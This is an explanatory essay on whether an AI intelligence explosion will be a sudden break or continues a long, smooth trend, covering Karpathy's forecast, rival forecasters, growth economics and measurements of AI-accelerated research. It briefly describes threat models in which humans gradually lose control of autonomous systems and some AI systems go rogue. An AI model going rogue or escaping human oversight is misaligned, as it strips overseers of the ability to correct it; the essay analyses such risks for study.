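# Is the intelligence explosion a coming break or a centuries-long process already under way?

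## What Karpathy claimed and what others predict

An intelligence explosion is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help more, so that progress in AI keeps speeding up. Most people who use the phrase are talking about the future. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later ran AI at Tesla, thinks the explosion started long ago. He explained why in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. Patel asked whether a million copies of Karpathy, working in parallel, would set off an intelligence explosion. Karpathy said he expected one, but that it would be business as usual, because humanity has been in one for decades and has been automating things for centuries. He predicted that economic growth will stay at about 2% a year.

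Patel expects economic growth to rise sharply, perhaps to 20% a year. At that rate, an economy doubles in less than four years, compared with 35 years at 2%.

### What the words mean

AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do any economically valuable task at least as well as a person. Karpathy has used this definition since OpenAI's early days, and he complains that people now quietly leave physical work out of it. He guesses that work someone could do from home makes up 10 to 20% of the economy, so an AGI limited to such work would still leave most tasks to people. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans in nearly every field. Karpathy considers it just more automation. When Patel objected that automation covers only what humans can already do, Karpathy replied that humans already invent new things.

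The statistician I. J. Good coined the term "intelligence explosion" in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good's argument doesn't specify how fast this would happen. The process could take a weekend or a century, and each step could take longer than the one before. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky later tried to address this gap. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) summarises his definition of an explosion, which is based on the return on cognitive investment and requires that thinking spent on improving thought speed up the returns to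 further thinking.

"Recursive self-improvement" causes more confusion, because people use it in at least three ways. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses it most strictly, for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with no human help. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says nobody has reached that point. Many forecasters use the phrase more broadly, for AI that contributes to better AI, which then contributes more. Karpathy uses it more broadly still, counting an engineer with a search engine and autocomplete as already part of the loop. So the claim that recursive self-improvement is already happening can be false, true or trivially true, depending on which meaning the speaker intends.

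An intelligence explosion, in the usual sense, requires a feedback loop strong enough that progress keeps accelerating. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) set the threshold at years of advances arriving within months, which they describe as a qualitative shift from the rapid but largely steady progress of recent years. Karpathy's centuries of automation would not meet that definition, and he doesn't say they would.

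### Karpathy's argument

Karpathy never laid his case out formally, but his answers to Patel amount to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Automation has been improving itself for centuries.
2. Transformative technologies such as computers and the iPhone cannot be found in the curve of gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what an economy produces.
3. AI is one more kind of computing.
4. AI will arrive in pieces and spread slowly.

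So growth stays at about 2% a year.

Karpathy traces self-improving automation from the machines of the Industrial Revolution to compilers, which translate code written by people into instructions for a processor, and then to search engines, code editors and coding agents. Each made it easier to build the next tools, and he sees no point in the sequence where a new kind of process begins. He says that the Earth, seen from space, was boring for a very long time and is now in the middle of a firecracker going off in slow motion.

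Karpathy arrived at his claim about GDP after assuming that AI ought to show up in the growth figures. He looked for the effects of earlier technologies there and could not find them. His explanation is that technologies develop and spread gradually. The first iPhone, for example, lacked an App Store and most of the other features that later made it matter. By the time a technology has matured and reached everybody, its effects have spread over so many years that they average out into the same exponential.

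Patel pushed hardest on whether AI is just more computing. He argued that a true AGI is labour itself, and would be like adding billions of talented people who start companies, invent products and work out for themselves where they fit in, as a skilled immigrant does. He pointed to Hong Kong and Shenzhen, which had decades of growth above 10% when many capable people had catching up to do. Karpathy answered that computers were labour too, since they took over information processing that people used to do for a living, and growth carried on as before. That is a fair reply to the idea that replacing workers must by itself raise growth, but it applies much less to a machine that replaces nearly all workers, including inventors.

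Karpathy expects AI to spread slowly because of the history of self-driving cars, which he worked on at Tesla for five years. Carnegie Mellon University had a truck driving itself in 1986. Around 2014 he took a flawless ride in a Waymo, and in 2025 he still considered the problem far from finished. He calls the slow progress a "march of nines", in which each step in reliability, such as from 90% to 99% or from 99% to 99.9%, takes the same amount of work. Even in call centres, which he thinks are unusually easy to automate, he expects AI to handle about 80% of the volume at first, while people handle the rest and supervise small teams of AIs.

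The premises about self-improving automation and steady GDP growth are harder to reconcile than Karpathy suggests. If tools help to build better tools, one would naively expect growth to accelerate. For growth to stay at 2%, something has to offset that acceleration, such as new ideas becoming harder to find about as fast as the tools for finding them improve. Karpathy gives no reason why that balance should survive AI. He extrapolates from the fact that it has survived everything else since the Industrial Revolution.

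Karpathy is also less sure of the conclusion than his "2%" suggests. Early in the exchange, Patel asked whether AI continues a "hyper-exponential" trend, and Karpathy said yes. On a hyper-exponential (or hyperbolic) curve, the percentage growth rate keeps rising, so each doubling comes sooner than the last, whereas in ordinary exponential growth the rate is constant and every doubling takes equally long. Minutes later, Karpathy confirmed that he expects the growth rate not to change, which contradicts his first answer. In that answer he was most likely describing how the curve looks, since he also said it would become extremely vertical, and any exponential looks vertical if you follow it far enough on ordinary axes.

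Patel then raised the longer record, in which growth went from almost nothing to 0.2% and then to 2%. Karpathy said he distrusted the data from before the Industrial Revolution but was "pretty willing to be convinced one way or another." He restated Patel's view, that a new source of cognition would unlock a backlog of cognitive work, and said only that he did not intuitively feel it.

An economy can grow at a steady 2% while people lose control of AI, and Karpathy is still concerned about the future. Asked about superintelligence, he said the most likely outcome is a gradual loss of understanding and then of control, as society layers autonomous systems everywhere and fewer and fewer people know how they work. He pictures many competing AI systems, some of which go rogue while others fight them off.

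### What Karpathy has said since

Karpathy quickly changed his mind about AI agents. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) recounts that Karpathy called agents "slop" in October 2025 and, two months later, "alien tools" that were rocking the programming profession. Ma (2026) reports in *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn't written a line of code in months* that Karpathy had stopped writing code himself by March 2026. According to a summary of a later talk, circulated as MarketNews' *Sequoia Ascent 2026*, the turning point came in December 2025 and agents have crossed a new threshold.

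That March he also ran an experiment he called autoresearch, in which a coding agent spent two days modifying the training code of a small language model without supervision. The agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, and a May profile in Fortune (2026) reports that the same changes cut a larger model's training time by 11%. This was close to recursive self-improvement but fell short of it. As Fortune (2026) explained in an earlier report from March, the agent was improving the training of a different and much smaller model, not its own.

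In May 2026 Karpathy joined Anthropic. His job there, according to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026), is to help launch a team that uses Claude to speed up research on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. The move doesn't contradict his earlier view, since he had already told Patel that AI labs would of course use AI to improve AI. He has since revised his estimate of how good agents are and how soon they would be useful. None of these later remarks discusses economic growth, so his forecast of 2% still comes from the October 2025 interview.

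### Four things "discontinuity" can mean

A good part of the interview went past its target because the two men had different breaks in mind. Karpathy kept objecting to a "discrete jump", a sudden "God in a box". Patel replied that he wasn't predicting one. Nobody living in 1770 or 1870 could have pointed to the single invention that changed everything, he said, and yet the growth rate went up tenfold. At least four claims hide behind the one word:

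- *A jump in AI ability.* One system is far better than the last, well above what the earlier trend would have predicted.
- *A faster pace of AI research.* Each new system may be only a little better, but the systems come much more often. The break is in the speed of progress.
- *A higher rate of GDP growth.* The economy moves from one growth regime, a long period with a roughly constant growth rate, to a faster one.
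- *A surprise.* People did not see it coming. This is a fact about the observers, and a perfectly smooth curve can produce it.

Each of these could happen without the others. Research could speed up tenfold inside a few companies while GDP hardly changed, if the results spread slowly. GDP growth could rise tenfold with no jump anywhere, which is how Patel describes the Industrial Revolution. Karpathy changed his mind about agents after using them daily, but an expert's surprise is poor evidence of a jump in ability. In his 2025 interview, he rejects both a jump in ability and a higher rate of GDP growth. He accepts that AI research will get faster, but as a continuation of what is already happening.

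### Where the main forecasters stand

Yudkowsky is the best-known proponent of the view that AI ability will jump. One of his main arguments is that human brains are not very different from those of chimpanzees, but only humans went to the Moon, so a modest change in design can have an enormous effect. He expects something similar from AI, possibly with little warning in the economic statistics, because regulation and slow adoption will keep AI out of much of the economy until very late. Yudkowsky and Karpathy therefore predict much the same GDP figures until the jump comes, so GDP data from before then would do little to settle which of them is right.

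Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, disagreed with Yudkowsky in a long written exchange in 2021. He expects continuous, accelerating progress. If a technology is about to be hugely valuable, he argued, many people will already be investing heavily in slightly worse versions of it, so those will appear first. He also argued that the chimpanzee comparison is misleading because evolution did not select for the ability to do science.

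In 2018 Christiano predicted that world output would double over a full four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. This became known as the "slow takeoff" view, a label that has confused people. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, nearly ten times Karpathy's figure.

Yudkowsky and Christiano struggled to find anything near-term to bet on. The best they found was whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave this an 8% chance and Yudkowsky at least 16%. AI systems reached gold-medal scores in 2025. This is weak evidence in Yudkowsky's favor, since he had thought it only about twice as likely as Christiano did.

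*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, is mainly about the pace of AI research. In the scenario, a fictional company's AI speeds up algorithmic progress by half in early 2026 and triples its pace by January 2027. A superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. By September the company makes about a year of algorithmic progress every week, and superintelligence follows around the end of the year. Kokotajlo's own dates have since moved later, then earlier. In late 2025 he was saying "around 2030." In a debate recorded in November 2026 and published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he said it was slightly more likely than not that AI companies would fully automate AI research in 2027.

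Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, described much the same mechanism in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. Hundreds of millions of automated researchers would compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. He also predicted an economic break, with growth of 30% a year or more as AI spreads into robotics and manufacturing.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sometimes sounds like Karpathy. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote that the takeoff has already started and that it feels gradual to people living through it. But he also thought AI might let researchers do a decade's work in a year or even a month, which Karpathy does not predict. In November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model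 capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes a version by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Under it, companies would commit not to pass each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. OpenAI's leaders probably expect AI to break from the old trend, since few people would propose such limits otherwise.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, uses language similar to Altman's. He told an audience of economists and central bankers in October 2026 to expect significant and rapid change, and wrote in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026) that we are evidently in the early stages of the singularity. People on opposite sides of this argument now say "It has already begun."

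Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, describes a break in society and the economy. He has said that AI's effect could be ten times as big as that of the Industrial Revolution and come perhaps ten times as fast. He is more careful about the research loop, and has said it remains to be seen whether it can close without a human in it.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, is probably the researcher who most clearly agrees with Karpathy. Narayanan predicts that even 100% automation of tasks in most cognitive jobs won't bring a discontinuity. He argues that people can hand AI whatever they understand well enough to specify as a task, but humans will still do the hard-to-formalise work between tasks, so they will remain the bottleneck. Patel has moved the other way since 2025. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he says he expects superintelligence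 by 2030.

### What surveys of researchers found

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. They defined an intelligence explosion for each of them as AI developing more advanced AI, which develops still more advanced AI "faster and better than the last time", so that capabilities grow exponentially until the process no longer needs people. Only two of the 25 clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, and 20 named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But in 16 of the interviews, researchers also raised technical doubts about explosive growth. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. One company researcher, rather like Karpathy, said people talk as if self-improvement will one day suddenly start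 working, when it seems much more gradual.

There are two reasons not to rely on these numbers. The authors invited 182 people and recruited partly through papers on recursive self-improvement and through personal contacts, so the sample probably overrepresents people who take the idea seriously. The definition also combines the two kinds of growth in dispute. Steps that each come faster than the last give hyperbolic growth, while "exponential growth" literally means growth at a constant percentage rate, which Karpathy could accept without changing his position.

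Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts asked a more specific question in a much larger survey of 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. They asked about the argument that, once AI does nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. About half of those who answered said the argument had at least a roughly even chance of being broadly correct. The question covered technology in general, not just AI research, but it did not cover GDP.

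Older surveys suggest a gap of decades between AGI and superintelligence. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) is a recent posting of a survey from 2012 and 2013. Its respondents gave superintelligence about a 10% chance of arriving within two years of human-level AI and a 75% chance within thirty. AI Impacts got similar results in 2022, with medians of 10% and 60%. Both surveys predate ChatGPT and agents that do AI research, so the same people would probably give different answers today.

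Specialists still disagree, though by less than one might think. In the November 2026 debate, Kokotajlo put the chance of a software-driven intelligence explosion within about three years at over 50%. His opponent, Ege Erdil, is a researcher at Google DeepMind whose median date for full automation is 2040. According to Patel, Erdil gave such an explosion a 10 to 20% chance and called this question his main disagreement with both Kokotajlo and Christiano.

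## Has economic growth been one smooth trend?

Karpathy's forecast of 2% growth extrapolates from a fairly narrow piece of history. Output per person in the United States has grown about 2% a year for 150 years (Jones 2026, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*), and the other richest economies have grown at roughly the same rate.

Total GDP is output per person multiplied by population, so it grows faster than 2% when the population is rising. World GDP also includes poor countries that are catching up. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) reports that the world produced twice as much in 2019 as in 2000, which works out to about 3.7% growth a year. The difference between these measures hardly matters when comparing 2% growth with 20%, but it matters for the distant past. The longest series track total world output, which before 1800 rose mostly because there were more people.

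An economy's doubling time in years is about 70 divided by its percentage growth rate. At 0.2% a year, an economy takes about 350 years to double, compared with 35 years at 2%. Over an eighty-year life, growth of 0.2% raises income by 17%, while growth of 2% raises it almost fivefold. At 20%, income would grow about two-million-fold, so that rate probably couldn't last a lifetime.

### Three readings of the long record

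US income per person has grown at a nearly constant percentage rate since 1870, apart from the Great Depression and the recovery from it. This is the constant exponential Karpathy has in mind. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes Jones's list of technologies from that period, which includes electrification, the combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet. None of them changed the long-run growth rate. If AI is like them, it won't either, but Jones thinks it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence would be different.

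Over a longer period, the straight line no longer fits. The economist Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) describes history as a series of growth regimes, which he fitted to estimates of world output covering two million years. In the version he prefers, output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming. His fitted doubling time for industry is 6.3 years, but world output was actually doubling about every 15 years when he wrote. He explained the gap by saying that the switch from farming to industry was slow and only about half complete.

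Each regime grew more than a hundred times faster than the one before. If the next one did the same, the economy would double about every two weeks. That estimate is based on very few earlier transitions, and another version of Hanson's model gives a range of 18 days to four years. The 6.3-year figure also doesn't match recent growth, since world output took 19 years to double after 2000.

His account of how a regime begins is more useful. A new way of growing starts as a small, fast-growing sector in a large, slow-growing economy, and it barely changes total growth until the sector is large. He tentatively suggests that science was this sector for the industrial regime. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took around a century to double. If AI is a sector of this kind, it would have little visible effect on GDP growth until it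 was large.

Roodman, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, fitted a single curve to world output since 10,000 BC. In his model, leaving out random shocks, the growth rate *g* depends on the size of the economy *y*:

*g* = *s* × *y*^*B*

Here *s* and *B* are constants. If *B* is zero, growth is exponential. If *B* is above zero, growth speeds up as the economy gets larger. Roodman gives his estimate of *B* as about 0.55 in a later reply to a critic. At that value, each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by about 1.46, so the next doubling takes only about two-thirds as long. An endless series of such doublings takes only about three times as long as the first one, so the curve reaches infinity on a definite date. With random shocks included, the median date is 2047, give or take 16 years.

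Roodman thinks the model predicts infinite output only because it leaves out something that would matter by then, such as the time people need to adopt inventions. When he added natural resources that the economy could use up, the simulated explosion turned into a collapse. He concludes that growth is unstable over the long run and that another explosion is possible, most plausibly through AI.

He also tested the curve by fitting it to the data up to a given date and simulating what came next. Output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulations, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile. The four data points since 1990 were all low. Growth was therefore faster than the hyperbola predicts in the nineteenth century and has been slower in recent decades. To follow the fitted curve, world output would have to grow by about 11% a year from 2019, reaching about $500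 trillion (in 1990 dollars) by 2037. An earlier hyperbola, which Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted to world population in 1960, did worse. They used it to predict, tongue in cheek, that population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026.

### More people, more ideas

The hyperbola has a plausible mechanism. One person can use an idea without taking it away from anyone else, so everyone can benefit from the additional ideas a larger population produces. For most of history, better ways to grow wheat or raise sheep increased the population rather than people's incomes, and the additional people came up with more ideas.

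Roodman uses a small example to show how growth can speed up. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, reinvestment doubles all four inputs. Doubling the labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling the technology doubles it again, so output reaches 4. In the next generation there is four times as much to reinvest, so each input grows by four units instead of one, from 2 to 6. The inputs have tripled, and output rises ninefold to 36. The acceleration depends on technology responding to the size of the economy. Robert Solow's classic growth model of the 1950s avoids explosive growth by letting technology improve at a fixed rate, whatever else happens.

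Then population growth came to depend less on output. Richer families had fewer children, and the gains went into living standards. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half. Davidson (2021) argues in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that this change helps explain both why world output accelerated over 10,000 years and why output per person in leading economies has grown steadily over the last 150 years. He adds in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that in the most plausible models ideas become harder to find, so even steady growth needs an exponentially growing population.

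On this account, growth stopped accelerating because people stopped using extra output to support a larger population. AI might restore that feedback loop if output could buy more artificial researchers. The historical figures don't show whether it will, but they are a reason not to treat 2% growth as a natural limit.

### How much the old numbers can bear

Karpathy distrusts data from before the Industrial Revolution, with good reason. Asterisk's *GDP We Really Don't Know How Good We Have It* traces the best-known estimates of income in the year 1 to a single 2009 paper, which had only one price of wheat for a whole century of Roman Egypt. The economic historian Gregory Clark called the older figures in this series "as real as the relics peddled around Europe in the Middle Ages." Defenders of the figures reply that putting numbers on the past forces historians to state their assumptions,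 and that the resulting debates have led to better estimates.

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel examined the data behind the hyperbola and found very little support for it. Some of the most widely used population figures, covering 10,000 to 400 BC, seem to come from one speculative paragraph in an older book. He thinks a one-off transition around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well. Garfinkel's account is a better historical argument for Karpathy's forecast than Karpathy's own, because a one-off transition gives no particular reason to expect another.

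Replying below Garfinkel's essay, Christiano accepted that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are too noisy to use. But he pointed out that growth also accelerated after 1500, where the data are better, and that a few separate exponentials fit that period badly. Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether growth rises in proportion to output (*B* = 1), when any *B* above zero is enough for an explosion. He was open to the idea that growth accelerates in episodes, but said this wouldn't rule out another one, since Hanson's episodes also point to a further jump.

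Poor data make it hard to choose between these accounts, but income per person can't have grown at a constant 2% a year. If it had grown that fast before 1870, people in 1520 would have had a thousandth of the income of people in 1870, too little to survive on. Growth must have been far slower before industrialization, regardless of how much the Romans earned.

### Where the computers went

In 1987 Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Karpathy ran into the same puzzle when he looked for the effect of computers on GDP. Jones notes that a desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as the computers people had in the 1970s, but that people are not 100 million times more productive.

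Much of the explanation is the delay between an invention and its effect on productivity. James Watt patented his steam engine in 1769, but the economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimated that steam added little to British productivity growth until after 1830. Electricity transformed factories about fifty years after Edison's experiments. Paul David, another economic historian, explained in 1990 that factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor and kept the old layout. The larger gains came once they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building.

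Chad Syverson, writing for the Economic Innovation Group (2026), describes an accounting problem that makes the delay look worse. A firm that pays its staff to reorganise around a new technology is investing, just as if it were building an office. Standard accounts record the cost but not the new organisation, so measured productivity is too low at first and too high later. Syverson and two colleagues found that productivity can be understated for well over a decade.

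Computers eventually showed up in the growth data, so Karpathy overstates his case when he says you can't find them there. US output per hour grew by nearly 3% a year from 1995 to 2004, about twice the rate of the 2010s, and economists usually give information technology much of the credit. But the boom ended, which supports his argument. Economic Innovation Group figures suggest that earlier technologies of this kind added 1 to 1.5 percentage points to annual productivity growth for a decade or two. An extra 1.5 points a year for ten years leaves an economy about 16% larger than it would otherwise have been, but growth then returns to its old rate.

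GDP also misses a lot of value. The economist William Nordhaus calculated that in 1800 an average worker had to work 5.4 hours to buy an amount of light that took less than half a second of work to buy in 1992. Asterisk reports that US real wages rose about 13-fold over that period by conventional measures, but between about 40-fold and 190-fold by Nordhaus's estimates, which allow for better goods. Spread over 192 years, the correction raises average wage growth only from about 1.3% a year to between 1.9% and 2.7%. With an error of that size, growth of 20% a year would still show up in the figures, but many of the ways AI might improve people's lives might not, so measured growth of 2% wouldn't prove that little had changed.

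### More research for the same growth

Computers may also have kept growth from falling, an effect that would not show up as a bump in GDP. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) treat growth as the number of researchers multiplied by research productivity, the growth each researcher produces. They estimate that US research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s. Growth did not rise with it, so research productivity must have fallen, by their estimate by a factor of 41.

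Their measure of effort is crude, since it leaves out foreign research and includes spending on music and films. But they found the same pattern in narrower cases that they could measure more carefully. For example, doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

This is the offset missing from Karpathy's argument. Each great invention may have only kept growth at 2%, and AI may do the same. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026) reports an estimate by Jones and Christopher Tonetti that automation accounts for around half of past growth.

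Karpathy's opponents can use the same finding. Research effort grew by 4.3% a year, doubling about every 16 years, and countries can't keep that up indefinitely once their populations stop growing. Without a new source of effort, growth should eventually drop below 2%. If AI made research effort double every year or two instead, it would be a remarkable coincidence if ideas became harder to find at exactly the rate needed to keep growth steady. But they would probably get harder to find faster than they do now, so ten times the research would not produce ten times the growth for long. Bloom and colleagues suggest that research productivity fell so quickly in semiconductors because effort there rose so sharply.

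### How a smooth curve can hide a tenfold change

Economic growth has not followed one exponential throughout, as Karpathy may be claiming. He is right that a self-reinforcing process has been under way for a very long time, if he means that people, ideas and output have built on one another and that automation has become part of this. But output per person in the leading economies has not been exploding in the usual sense for the last 150 years, because its growth rate has not been rising.

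A smooth curve also doesn't mean a constant growth rate. Suppose growth rose from 0.2% to 2% over a century. The growth rate itself would rise by only about 2.3% a year, from 0.2% to 0.205% in the first year, so a graph of output would have no kink. A rise from 2% to 20% over twenty years would also be hard to spot at first, because after three years growth would be about 2.8%, which looks like an ordinary boom.

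## When does AI that improves AI run away?

Search engines and code editors helped engineers build better search engines and code editors, but the rate of economic growth did not change. Karpathy expects AI that does AI research to leave it unchanged too. Whether he is right depends on how strong the feedback is. In economists' models, each round of improvement comes faster than the last if the feedback is above a certain threshold, and more slowly if it is below.

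### A loop with a threshold

Let *A* be software efficiency, roughly the amount of AI work that a given stock of chips can do, and let *R* be research effort. In the standard model, *A* grows at a percentage rate proportional to

*R*^*λ* × *A*^(−*β*)

The exponent *λ* describes how well researchers work in parallel. If it is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is lower, they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent *β* describes how quickly ideas get harder to find, which Bloom and colleagues measured in computer chips. When *β* is above zero, a constant research effort produces slower and slower growth.

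Until recently, *R* was mostly people. A better compiler made each engineer more productive but did not add engineers. If AI does all the research, doubling the efficiency of a company's software doubles the number of AI researchers it can run on the same chips, so *R* rises in proportion to *A*. The growth rate then depends on *A*^(*λ*−*β*), and progress accelerates only if *r* = *λ*/*β* is greater than 1. This ratio, called the returns to research, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

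Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months. If *λ* is 1 and *β* is 0.5, then *r* is 2 and the next two doublings take 8.5 and 6 months. Ten doublings, which make the software about a thousand times as efficient, take a little over three years. If *λ* is 0.5 and *β* is 1, then *r* is 0.5, the next two doublings take 17 and 24 months, and ten doublings take 75 years. AI does all the research in both cases, but progress speeds up only in the first, so full automation doesn't guarantee an explosion, contrary to what Good thought.

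Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, agree with Karpathy that feedback loops are old. Most technologies arguably have them, and AI has had them for a long time. In their model, whether growth accelerates depends on the combined strength of the loops. It does if a 1% improvement in software raises the flow of further improvements by more than 1%, with people and chips held fixed. In industries from farming to semiconductors, the figure has been well below 1%. AI could raise it gradually as it takes over more of the research, and nothing dramatic would happen on the day the figure passed 1%. So Karpathy could be right that no new kind of process begins at any point and still be wrong about future growth.

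### Estimates of the returns to research

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson, who work with the research group Forethought, estimated *r* from history by comparing the pace of software progress with the growth in the number of researchers. For example, if efficiency doubled three times while cumulative research effort doubled twice, *r* would be 1.5. They concluded that *r* is probably above 1, and that companies could go from fully automated research to dramatically better AI within months, without new chips.

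The weak point is the measure of effort. Those researchers also had far more computing power each year, which probably accounts for some of the progress. The more it contributed, the lower *r* is when the stock of chips is fixed.

Cunningham and colleagues measured AI's ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. They calculated that acceleration sustains itself if each additional point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Engineers' own reports of how much AI speeds them up suggest a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, or three-fifths of the threshold, and the researchers think this has been rising. The technology writer Ramez Naam estimated in September 2026 that the feedback loop was five to ten times too weak to sustain acceleration.

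In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) separates two kinds of progress that the basic model combines. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much research each chip produces on those tasks. Improving only one eventually stops helping. If only efficiency improves, the tasks humans still have to do limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same chips over more tasks. An explosion therefore needs returns above 1 on both.

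Tadepalli measured capability by the length of task that AI can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has found that this length doubles every four to seven months. Tadepalli estimates the returns at 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52). When he ran simulations that accounted for the uncertainty in all the inputs, a software intelligence explosion occurred in 49% of them.

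The 49% mostly reflects uncertainty about how fast efficiency improves, for which published estimates differ by a factor of ten. None of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress exploded, compared with 85% of those with the fastest fifth. Tadepalli also counts only the chips that run AI researchers, not those needed for experiments and for training new models. A shortage of chips for either would make an explosion less likely than his figure suggests.

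### Can more researchers make up for fixed chips?

That shortage is the main objection from researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, and at Mechanize, a start-up founded by former Epoch staff. An automated researcher has to test its ideas, and tests use chips. A million of them sharing today's chips might spend most of their time waiting for results.

How much this matters depends on how easily more research labour can make up for a lack of computing power, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. Suppose labour and chips start out equally important, and AI multiplies the labour by 100 while the chips stay fixed. If the elasticity is 2, research output rises about 30-fold. If it is 1, output rises tenfold. If it is 0.5, output almost doubles, and no amount of extra labour could more than double it. In that case the loop stalls however good the ideas are, because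 *R* stops rising with *A*.

Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have also reduced the computing power each experiment needs, so researchers can run more experiments on the same chips. This is a good answer if small experiments reliably predict what will work in a large model, but a much weaker one if many important ideas only show their value at full scale. Past data can't settle the matter because companies have never had to make progress with a fixed stock of chips.

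Training takes time as well as chips. In the basic model, if *r* is above 1, software efficiency reaches infinity on a definite date, as world output does in Roodman's curve. In the example where *r* is 2, that date is about 41 months after the start. But the 15th doubling would have to take less than three days, and training a large model now takes much longer.

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord turned this into a general result in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), which showed that growth can't reach a vertical asymptote unless the time each round of improvement takes shrinks towards zero. If each new system takes at least a month to build, at most twelve rounds fit into a year, however large the improvement in each. Growth can still be faster than any exponential without reaching infinity in a finite time. For instance, if *A* increases at a rate proportional to *A* × log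 *A*, the exponent grows exponentially.

Ord's result counts against a literal singularity, but much less against an intelligence explosion. Twelve rounds of improvement a year, each bigger than the last, could easily produce years of advances within months, which is Chan and colleagues' threshold for an intelligence explosion.

### How much faster AI research has become

The best outside measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

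Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. One explanation is that Anthropic's older scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do.

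METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, though *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. The 80% estimate is the most important figure for the feedback loop and the hardest to check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other AI developers speed up.

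Anthropic's estimate was close to METR's, which is somewhat reassuring. In August the company reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the central estimate in the private version of that report was just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), from November, reports that its agents, working without help, succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, notes that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI had cautioned in September that overall progress would probably rise more slowly than measures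 of researchers' activity, since research has many possible bottlenecks and people still choose the priorities.

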